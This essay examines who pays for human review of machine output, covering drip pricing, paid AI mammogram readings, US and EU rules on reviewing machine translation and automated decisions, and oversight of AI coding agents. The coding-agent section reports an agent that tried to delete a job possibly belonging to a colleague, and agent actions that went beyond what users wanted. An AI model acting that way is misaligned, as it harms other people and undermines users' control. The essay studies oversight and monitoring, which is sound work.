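*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary, Sweeney and Tadelis, 2021) describes an experiment by StubHub, a ticket resale website, on the effect of showing fees late. In August 2015, StubHub randomly divided its American users into two groups. One group saw prices that included all fees from the start, while the other saw prices without fees until checkout. Users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to buy a ticket. They also chose better, more expensive seats.

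A seller could sell more human review the same way. Suppose a translation company advertises a human-edited service at a low price per word and adds a project fee at checkout. By then the buyer has uploaded the document and chosen the languages, and may accept the fee rather than start again elsewhere. The company would probably sell more edited translations than if it had shown the full price first. StubHub's late fees led people to choose better seats, so late fees might also lead some buyers to choose a second proofreader.

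Showing a charge late could instead reduce purchases if the charge is for the review itself. StubHub's buyers could avoid the fee only by giving up the ticket, but someone offered a $60 human check after ordering a nearly free machine translation can decline the check and keep the translation. The low price they have just seen may also make $60 look expensive. This is a guess, because the StubHub experiment did not test an optional extra. A seller could easily test it by randomly showing half its customers the price of the checked version at the start and the other half the price of the check at the end.

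If a paid human review were preselected and shown only late in the purchase, both the default and the late disclosure of the fee would increase sales. Some customers would also buy a review they didn't want, and if they felt tricked, the seller might lose more from complaints than it gained from the extra reviews.

### Mammograms with an extra reading for a fee

RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, offers women who come for breast cancer screening an optional paid check that uses software made by its subsidiary DeepHealth. The check has cost about $40, and insurance usually doesn't cover it.

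Whereas Rev's customers pay for a person to check a machine, RadNet's pay mainly for a machine to check a person. A radiologist reads every woman's mammogram, and women who pay extra also have the images analysed by AI software. AuntMinnie's *Study shows women will pay for AI breast cancer screening exam* explains that an expert breast radiologist then reviews the cases in which the software and the first radiologist disagree. The software can analyse every image cheaply, so the expert can concentrate on the doubtful cases. Like confidence thresholds in document processing, this arrangement leaves a gap, because the expert doesn't review a case if the radiologist and the software both miss a tumour.

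At the end of 2024, RSNA, the radiological society where DeepHealth presented its results, reported that 36% of women were choosing the service and that the share was growing. Few published figures show how many customers buy an optional check. The share was much higher than the 7% who opted for green electricity, perhaps because the women were buying protection for themselves and were already thinking about cancer when they got the offer.

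The first results covered 747,604 women screened at ten clinical practices over a year. Radiologists found cancer 43% more often among women who had paid than among those who had not. The extra check accounts for only part of that difference, because women with a higher risk were more likely to buy it. Awesome Capital's *Self-Pay, AI-Enhanced Breast Cancer Screening Detected More Cancers* (2024), a reposted news story, says that the researchers attributed "21% of that increase" to the AI. They probably meant 21 of the 43 percentage points, rather than 21% of the 43, which is about nine points, because RadNet says its later ASSURE study found that the service raised detection by 21.6% over standard 3D mammography.

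If the service raised detection by 21.6%, the women who paid for it would have had about 18% more detected cancers than the others even without it. This modestly supports the targeting interpretation, because the women who bought the check were, on average, more likely to need it. But the fee may also have excluded high-risk women who could not afford $40, and comparing averages would not reveal them.

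The price seems reasonable if the benefit is real. If ordinary screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women, a 21.6% increase would find about one more, so 1,000 women would pay a total of $40,000 for roughly one additional cancer found. Some of the additional cancers may grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding them would lead to unnecessary treatment. RSNA reports that a recall for further tests was 15% more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis among women who had paid, so the extra detections did not come simply from recalling more healthy women, though the difference may be partly because the women who paid were at higher risk.

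RadNet and DeepHealth supplied these results and profit from the service. The most convincing test would give the extra reading free to a random half of the women who want it. The two groups would have the same average risk, so any difference in detection would come from the extra reading.

### Paying with effort to check AI output

Checking also takes effort, which researchers can vary in the laboratory. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They could accept its answer or solve the maze themselves. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how easy the AI's explanation was to check and how much money participants could earn.

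All three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. An explanation helped when it made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze, and people relied on the AI less blindly when a correct answer paid more. These results fit the buyer's rule for paid review. Some people who seem careless may therefore be responding sensibly to a tedious check with little at stake.

People solving a maze can find every error if they make the effort. Making a check easier will help less when even a careful reader would miss the error, as someone buying a Spanish translation would if they didn't know Spanish.

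Participants also kept the reward for their own checking, whereas people who correct captions do it mostly for others. Researchers could test the shortfall explanation directly by giving people a budget to buy checks of AI output, with some errors costing the buyer money and others costing another participant. If people bought many fewer checks in the second case, losses to others would explain part of the shortfall.

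### Whether defaults move businesses

Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2017), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*, found that defaults can influence companies even on a monthly purchase, where they might be expected to compare costs. In 2016 a Swiss electricity supplier made renewable power the default for 234,105 households and 7,889 businesses whose default had been conventional power. The table shows the share who took conventional power or one of two renewable packages.

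| Customers | Year | Conventional | Renewable | Premium renewable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 2015 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Households | 2016 | 11.4% | 85.8% | 2.8% |
| Businesses | 2015 | 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Businesses | 2016 | 16.4% | 82.7% | 0.9% |

Large users were no more likely to switch back than small ones. The share of businesses on renewable power rose by about 83 percentage points in both the quarter that used the least electricity and the quarter that used the most. Switching back would have saved a business about one centime (0.01 Swiss francs) per kilowatt-hour, so a firm using 500,000 kilowatt-hours a year could have saved about 5,000 francs a year by filling in a form.

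But the supplier also changed its prices. In 2015 businesses paid an average of 0.12 francs per kilowatt-hour for conventional power during the day, and in 2016 they paid the same for renewable power. Night prices also matched. A business that did nothing would therefore have seen little change in its bill, and may not have realised that it could pay less. A preselected human edit that added $60 to the price of a nearly free translation would be much easier to notice.

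The effect of a default also depends on how often a business has to decide. In a randomised trial of household electricity pricing, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2017) found a large default effect even though opting out took only a phone call or a visit to a website. Electricity customers can leave a contract alone for years, whereas a company that orders translations one at a time sees the options with every order and has more chances to reject a preselected check. But many businesses set up their software once and then send it thousands of documents. For them the default may have an even stronger effect than it did in Switzerland, because changing it could require a developer's time.

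The way a seller presents a price can influence even experienced buyers. On StubHub, fees shown late in the purchase affected experienced users as well as new ones. A business that buys review repeatedly also sees the fee on every invoice, but doesn't see the errors that reviewers prevented unless the seller lists them. A business that starts with review by default may therefore gradually drop it, even if the machine has not improved.

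None of these studies shows how many business customers would keep paid review if it were the default. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the effects of nudges are often smaller than reported and hard to predict in a new setting. A seller could find out by randomly assigning new business accounts to opt-in or opt-out review at the same price and comparing their review rates a year later. It would also need to check a sample of unreviewed output from both groups to see whether the customers who opted out had little to lose by skipping review.

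## Laws that require human review of machine output

A business can untick a preselected check, but American hospitals and clinics must have certain translations checked whether they want to or not. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. According to the text in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review it if any of these conditions applies:

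- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A surgical consent form meets all three conditions, and a notice about parking probably meets none. Providers have to decide for themselves how to classify everything in between. Almost any clinical text contains technical language, so a strict reading would leave little that could be machine-translated without human review.

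Slator reported that an earlier version of the HHS rule similarly treated automated translation as sufficient only if a qualified translator had reviewed it and edited it as needed.

### Who pays and who enforces

The rule applies to health programs that receive federal money, programs that HHS runs and the insurance marketplaces. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, says this includes virtually every organisation in the American health care system. The rule could help many people. KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports that about 28.5 million people in the US had limited English in 2024.

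Providers must offer language help free of charge, so they cannot bill patients for human review. A hospital must therefore pay for the review even if patients would bear most of the loss from a mistranslation.

HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to providers, explains who may review machine translations. A qualified translator must have shown that they can write and understand both languages, and must be able to handle specialised terms without adding or omitting anything. Employees do not qualify only because they call themselves bilingual. In an emergency, a paramedic may use machine translation while looking for an interpreter, but a translator must check the text as soon as practicable. If a text meets none of the three conditions, the provider can skip the review but should warn patients that the translation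 may contain errors.

The same office enforces the rule, and patients can file complaints with it. But patients who need a translation would have difficulty noticing that it left out a drug or changed a dose, so they are more likely to complain about getting no translation.

### The rule is still in force

HHS gave providers until July 5, 2025 to implement the language requirements fully. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended protection to gender identity. HHS confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026). The review requirement was still in the federal code on July 20, 2026.

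Enforcement may weaken even if the text stays the same. On July 23, HHS announced that under Title VI, an older civil rights law, it would act only on intentional discrimination and no longer on policies that unintentionally harm one group more than others. Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might argue that an unreviewed translation is a mistake rather than discrimination. But the duty to have a translator review certain texts is specific, and HHS has not repealed it.

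### Nobody has measured compliance

No published study appears to show how often American health care providers have their machine translations reviewed. Dynamic Language's *The Machine Translation Guardrail in Section 1557* claims that most health systems use some machine translation for patients and that most could not show from their records which texts a person had reviewed. That is plausible because the rule's language-access section does not require providers to keep such records. But Dynamic Language sells language services and gives no data to support the claim.

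No enforcement case over an unreviewed machine translation seems to have become public. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *OCR News Releases & Bulletins* lists announcements from June and July 2026 about ransomware, Title VI and the Mississippi ruling, but none about translation. The office still pursues failures of communication. In September, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient in the emergency department. The lack of translation cases may mean that hospitals are complying or that patients aren't noticing the errors.

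The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2026) reports that providers and insurers are trying AI on text they consider low-risk, such as pre-visit instructions, preventive care reminders and post-discharge notes. They are using it to support human translators, not replace them. The pilots CHCF describes include those at Children's Hospital Los Angeles and Contra Costa Health System. Post-discharge notes are a surprising item to consider low-risk, since a patient at home may rely on them to decide when to call a doctor.

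#### Many patients get no translation

Hospitals can also avoid paying for review by handing out the English version, because the review requirement applies only when they use machine translation. Doing so may still violate their general duty to provide meaningful access.

Leaving documents in English was common before the 2024 rule. *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined records from a New England hospital for 2017 to 2022. Only 8 of 100 patients who preferred another language had received their discharge instructions in it. The sample had equal numbers from five language groups, which gave smaller languages extra weight, but only 4 of the 20 Spanish speakers had received instructions in Spanish. In *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, the figure was 55%, compared with 99% for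 English speakers. Neither study shows whether the rule has increased or reduced translation.

Patients who get English text often find their own translation. *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* describes Spanish-speaking caregivers who put untranslated medical information through translation software or asked their children to translate it. A hospital could therefore have a person review every translation it issues while many of its patients rely on unreviewed ones. The rule does not cover translation software on a patient's phone, and the hospital has no record of the software's output.

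### What the Justice Department told federal agencies

While hospitals were preparing to comply, other parts of the federal government were encouraging machine translation. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on improving access for people with limited English. In July, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent agencies a memo on carrying out the new order, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025), in which she encouraged them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money.

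The memo does not mention human review. The closest passage says that information about services an agency considers "mission critical" should be "translated accurately" and carry a clear note that English is the authoritative version. Bondi did not explain how an agency without a translator would know that a translation was accurate. The note may also shift the risk of an error to the reader. Someone who misses a deadline because the translation gave the wrong date will find it harder to blame the agency if the page said that only the English version counted.

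The government's own guide, *Introduction to translation technology*, gives different advice: "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator." Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) pointed out the discrepancy, and the Justice Department declined to comment on how agencies should limit the risk. Michael Boyce, who formerly led an AI team at the Department of Homeland Security, told Nextgov that agencies should not just switch on a translation tool and assume it is perfect. He also said that refusing to use such tools has risks, because they can help agencies translate more material faster.

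The National Health Law Program explains in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change the duties of organisations that receive federal funds. A hospital must therefore have a translator check its machine-translated consent forms, but the memo does not require a federal agency to do the same for a disaster aid form.

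Other departments have since withdrawn their own language rules. Dynamic Language's *DHS Rescinded Its Title VI Language Access Guidance* reports that the Department of Homeland Security rescinded its guidance for funding recipients in 2026, and that the Department of Labor rescinded parts of its regulations in July. Complaining is also less convenient now that the Justice Department has suspended LEP.gov, a website that linked to each agency's complaint process (The Washington Times, 2026). A bill introduced in January 2026 would require the attorney general to set up a system for complaints about language barriers.

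### Two European approaches

European Union law has no general equivalent of the American translation rule. Its rules on human involvement mainly cover decisions about people, and the two best-known provisions leave more discretion about when a person looks at the machine's output.

| Law | Who decides whether a person reviews an output | When the review happens |
|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557 rule | The government, for high-stakes text | Normally before the patient relies on it |
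| GDPR Article 22 | Usually the person affected | After the decision |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | Usually the organisation using the system | When the people overseeing it choose to intervene |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The review is free, but the person must request it, much like an appeal against an account ban under the Digital Services Act.

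The effect of a right to request human review depends on how many people use it. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 500 of them wrongly. If one in five of those 500 asks for human review and the reviewer corrects 90% of the mistakes in those cases, 90 people get their loans and 410 do not. Some of the 410 may not know they could have asked, or that software made the decision. But the lender saves the cost of reviewing thousands of refusals nobody disputes.

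European data protection authorities have said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. They say the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Adding a person who always follows the score may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

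Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limitations, override their outputs and stop them. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. In general, nobody has to check each output, so a bank might comply by monitoring its software and investigating unusual results, even if its staff review very few individual decisions.

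One exception comes closer to the American rule. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for police and border authorities. A false match could lead to someone's arrest, and matches are rare enough for people to check them all.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that the EU proposed in 2025 and agreed in 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 mostly won't apply to ordinary translation software. The act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that need not count as high-risk.

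### The case for and against compulsory review

The best evidence on whether medical translations need a human check comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared translations by professionals and by Microsoft's translation software of 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had given to families, in four languages. Other translators graded the results without knowing which ones the software had produced. The table shows how many sets contained at least one error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

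| Language | Software | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8 of 34 (24%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Vietnamese | 28 of 34 (82%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |
| Simplified Chinese | 30 of 34 (88%) | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| Somali | 33 of 34 (97%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |

One error in the study turned a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into a "test tube". The software was a specialised translation program and not a large language model, and newer systems may do considerably better. The professionals' results also show that human work does not guarantee accuracy. Martos and colleagues did not test human-corrected machine translations, which are what the rule requires.

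#### Cost and delay

Editing is inexpensive enough to weaken the objection about cost. The median set of instructions was 243 words long, so editing it would cost about $7 to $15 at Tolentino's prices for general text, or up to $44 if medical text cost three times as much. If editing halved the share of Spanish instructions with such an error, to the professionals' 12%, it would be worth $44 if each error cost the patient and everyone else a total of about $370 or more. The threshold would be lower for the other three languages.

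Hospitals can also spread the cost of review by reusing corrected text. In the Seattle sample, 27 of the 34 sets of instructions consisted entirely of standard text. The researchers avoided picking the same standard text twice, so its share of all discharges may be even higher. If a translator corrects a standard text once and the hospital gives it to 1,000 patients, a $44 review costs about 4 cents per patient. Only instructions written for an individual need a new review each time.

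Delay is harder to deal with, because a family going home the same day cannot wait days for a translation. Martos and colleagues write that professional translation may take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes several days. Providers are under similar pressure with spoken interpreting. In Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026), a survey of 123 healthcare leaders, one in five would use AI immediately, and about three-quarters would consider it after waiting five minutes for a human interpreter. Boostlingo sells interpreting technology, and MultiLingual's *Boostlingo Report Shows Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* notes that the sample was not meant to be representative.

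Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, suggest that software should produce a draft as soon as staff request a translation, so the translator can start editing at once. This would help, but they also say many health systems have too few translators to meet demand.

#### Languages with few translators

When translators are scarce, compulsory review may leave some patients with nothing they can read. Suppose 100 patients are going home and the hospital's translators have time for only 30 of them. The other 70 could get either unreviewed machine translations or the English text. At the Seattle error rates, about 54 of the 70 machine translations would be free of errors that could affect care if the patients all spoke Spanish, but only about 12 would be if they all spoke Vietnamese.

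Withholding the machine translation may therefore do more harm than good for Spanish speakers, especially if they would then use a free app at home. The rule looks much more sensible for Vietnamese speakers. Somali is the hardest case, because its speakers may wait longest for a translator, but only one in 34 sets of machine-translated instructions was free of such errors. Having an interpreter explain the instructions aloud would probably be safer than giving Somali speakers the machine translation.

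Supporters of compulsory review can reply that the rule already exempts low-stakes text and allows for emergencies. A further exemption could depend on the language. Lopez and colleagues want HHS to set acceptable error rates and replace the single standard with language-specific ones. Hospitals would then need to test each system on their own documents. This policy would save the most work in Spanish, but speakers of languages such as Somali would still have to wait for a translator until the software improved.

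#### Signatures without reading

A law can require a translator's approval, but an overworked translator can give it after a glance. A doctor could do the same with the sign-off Ontario has proposed for AI-drafted notes.

Lopez and colleagues propose storing, for every translation, the machine's draft, the final version, the translator's identity and the time spent editing. An inspector could then calculate the review rate and spot a translator who approved 1,000 words in ten seconds. To count the errors that translators missed, the inspector would still need someone to recheck a sample of the approved texts.

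They also suggest occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited. That might keep some translators alert, but others would soon learn to change a word to avoid the question.

#### Warnings and standards as alternatives

Some states rely partly on disclosure. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* explains that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications to patients if no person has reviewed them, and that Texas requires providers to disclose their use of AI in health care. California providers can therefore either review a message or label it. Many may choose the label because it costs almost nothing. It could prompt a patient to ask for an interpreter, but the patient cannot tell from it which sentence is wrong.

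Lawmakers could instead set a standard for the result and let providers decide how to meet it, as the settlements over Harvard's and MIT's captions did. A hospital with excellent Spanish software could then assign its translators to Somali. But someone would have to measure errors regularly, and the government does not yet publish even how many machine translations people have reviewed.

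## Review of the work of AI coding agents

Nobody has counted how many machine-translated consent forms American hospitals review, but software companies can measure review more easily because their tools log each approval and comment. An AI coding agent is a program that takes a request in plain language, such as "fix the login page", then reads the code, runs commands and edits files. The agent can ask the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. After it finishes, a colleague can read the proposed edits, called a pull request, before anyone merges them into the company's shared code.

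Both checks mostly take time rather than money. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At five seconds each, 200 requests take about 17 minutes. More time may be lost while the agent waits for a user who is away.

### Users approve 97% of permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or modifying files. Users could approve certain commands in advance or turn off all requests. Human review was therefore opt-out, whereas buyers of translations and transcripts usually have to opt in.

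According to The Decoder's summary of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the coding agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The study cautions that manual approval was the default, so some of the increase may come from people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike handing over control may also have quit before their 750th session.

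Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong instead of approving each step. But an agent that doesn't stop for approval also does more between messages, which gives the user more to interrupt.

By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. Users approved 97% of the requests they did get. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%, so the share of requests users refused had fallen by more than half.

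Most requests are for routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The agent may have improved between the two posts, or users may have become less attentive. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A plan is easier to judge than a line of shell commands, and a user may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

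#### Dangerous commands among the routine ones

Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers to find out how many dangerous requests people catch. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after more than 50 requests.

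At that catch rate, asking a person about every action stops a smaller share of errors than checking a random fifth, which stopped 18% in the first section's example. It is also expensive. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer's time is worth $100 an hour, spending five seconds on each request costs about $139 per 1,000 requests, or roughly $1,020 per dangerous command caught.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. In the maze experiments, people checked an AI's answer more carefully when a correct answer paid more, so developers with a real database at risk might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. But they would have to catch several times as many to catch even half of them.

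### A classifier replaces the person

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which software decides whether each action may go ahead:

1. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without a check.
2. For most other actions, a classifier (a separate AI model) looks at what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. It quickly approves most actions and examines the rest more carefully.
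3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

In one incident Anthropic logged, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. Auto mode is designed to block actions like this.

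On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default could keep it. In October the company announced it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps. It also stopped charging users on those plans for the classifier's computing costs. Users who want to approve each action themselves must now change a setting. The experiments on defaults suggest that many people who would have kept manual approval if it were the default will keep auto mode just as readily.

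#### How well the classifier works

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through, so asking a person as well would have raised the total to 943.

The classifier did somewhat worse on mistakes from real work. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which usually does little harm because the agent can try another way.

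Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show the rate of harm in ordinary use.

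All these results come from the company that sells the product, which has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and a busier agent usually means more paid usage. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that auto mode is safer than approving requests out of habit.

The case against careful approval is much weaker. Anthropic wrote that for someone who checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who is about to change a hospital's patient database therefore has to recognise the risk and turn manual approval back on, because the default setting does not do this automatically.

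### Paying for a second machine

The person who used to approve individual actions may still read the finished code, and Anthropic also sells help with that. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a service in which several AI agents look for bugs in a pull request, check one another's findings and post comments. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

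Anthropic's code review service is opt-in, and according to its documentation, *Code Review*, only an owner of the organisation's account can switch it on. The owner then chooses, for each repository, whether reviews run once per pull request, after every update to it, or only on request. Anthropic bills for reviews separately from the subscription. Reviewing a pull request with five updates could cost about $100 if the software checks each one.

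Owners can also cap monthly spending. Once the company reaches its cap, the service skips further reviews and leaves a comment to that effect. Whether a change is reviewed can therefore depend on when in the month it is submitted rather than how risky it is, so a spelling correction on the 2nd may be reviewed while a change to the payment system on the 28th is not.

If one change in ten contains a significant bug and the service finds half of them, a $20 review is worth its price when such a bug costs at least $400. Fixing an outage can easily cost more than that, but $20 might be too much for an internal tool with three users.

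#### More comments, but from whom

The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it began using the service to 54% afterwards. The 54% includes comments from the service's software, so these figures don't show whether the share that people commented on rose, fell or stayed the same.

The comments seem to be useful. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, and in one case the service caught a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed it. But the 1% includes only the false alarms that engineers marked, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the service missed.

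The review rate counts only checks by people, so checks by software do not raise it. They do lower the error rate of the code that people receive, and a bug that software catches is as harmless to users as one that a person catches. If review served only to prevent bugs, the buyer would have little reason to care who did it.

Companies also expect a human reviewer to learn how the code works, which helps when it breaks at night. A colleague may also know that a customer depends on behaviour that looks like a mistake. If the same company's models write and review the code, they may misinterpret the task in the same way, as might happen when a second program reviews an appeal against an account ban. Using another company's model as the reviewer might reduce this risk, but that model would also lack the colleague's knowledge of the customer.

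Anthropic's Code Review can neither approve nor block a change, so a person gives the final approval and remains responsible for it, much as a doctor does when signing an AI-drafted note. But a developer who sees that the software found no problems may approve the change without reading it. That approval would count as human review even though only software had examined the code.

Developers appear to be cautious about trusting AI reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, 89% of respondents who dealt with AI comments on pull requests checked whether the comments were valid. Checking takes time, and the study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more code. AI review may also encourage people to submit more. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate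 the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer with projects that did not. In the projects that adopted it, contributions from people jumped at first but later fell below those in the comparison group, while bots submitted more and larger changes.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in human review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

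| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

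The percentages don't show that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in the later period. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. In the later period, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier ones. People reviewed about 211 of them and left 99 unreviewed, nine times as many as before.

The typical reviewer also kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers probably read many pull requests less closely, since they had twice as many and each was nearly twice as long. Still, a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, just as a doctor can read a medical note carefully and leave it unedited.

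#### Trust or lack of time

He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month and found no difference in how often a person reviewed AI-written ones and others. The AI-written ones also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval. This is evidence against the explanation that reviewers checked less because they had learned that AI-written code was good, since they should then have skipped AI-written code more often than other code.

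The waiting times suggest a shortage of reviewers instead. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received written comments from a person took at least 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times fell in 2026 because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

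Other companies show a similar loss of attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use.

Some of the gap may reflect who uses AI most. The review rate for developers the paper calls "fleet operators" dropped below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for code with detectable AI use and to 46% for code without it. If heavy AI users take up reviewers' time, colleagues who write their own code get less feedback too.

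The work of reviewing an agent's code falls on people who did not choose to use the agent. A contributor can now produce a change in minutes and send it to a volunteer who needs an hour to understand it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

#### Why few reversals do not mean few errors

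Developers can revert, or undo, a code change that causes trouble. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly. This is good evidence that the quality of the code did not collapse, but it leaves several other possibilities open.

A developer reverts a change only if someone notices a problem and undoing the change is the easiest solution. Writing a fix is often easier, especially once other code depends on the change. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired new AI-written code or old bugs that developers finally had time for. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which points towards old bugs.

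The share of output that is reversed can also fall while the number of reversals rises. Reversals per developer grew by about 40%, but total output grew faster. Releasing more features in the same month does not make a bug less harmful to the customer who encounters it.

Some errors take longer to appear than the study's follow-up period. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and tangled code causes problems only when someone needs to change it. The company could find more of these errors by auditing a random sample of merged changes and by counting outages and security incidents as well as reversals.

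### When the error is on someone else's website

A bad code change can usually stay in a pull request until someone reads it, but an agent that submits a form on a public website affects other people immediately, and its user may be unable to undo it.

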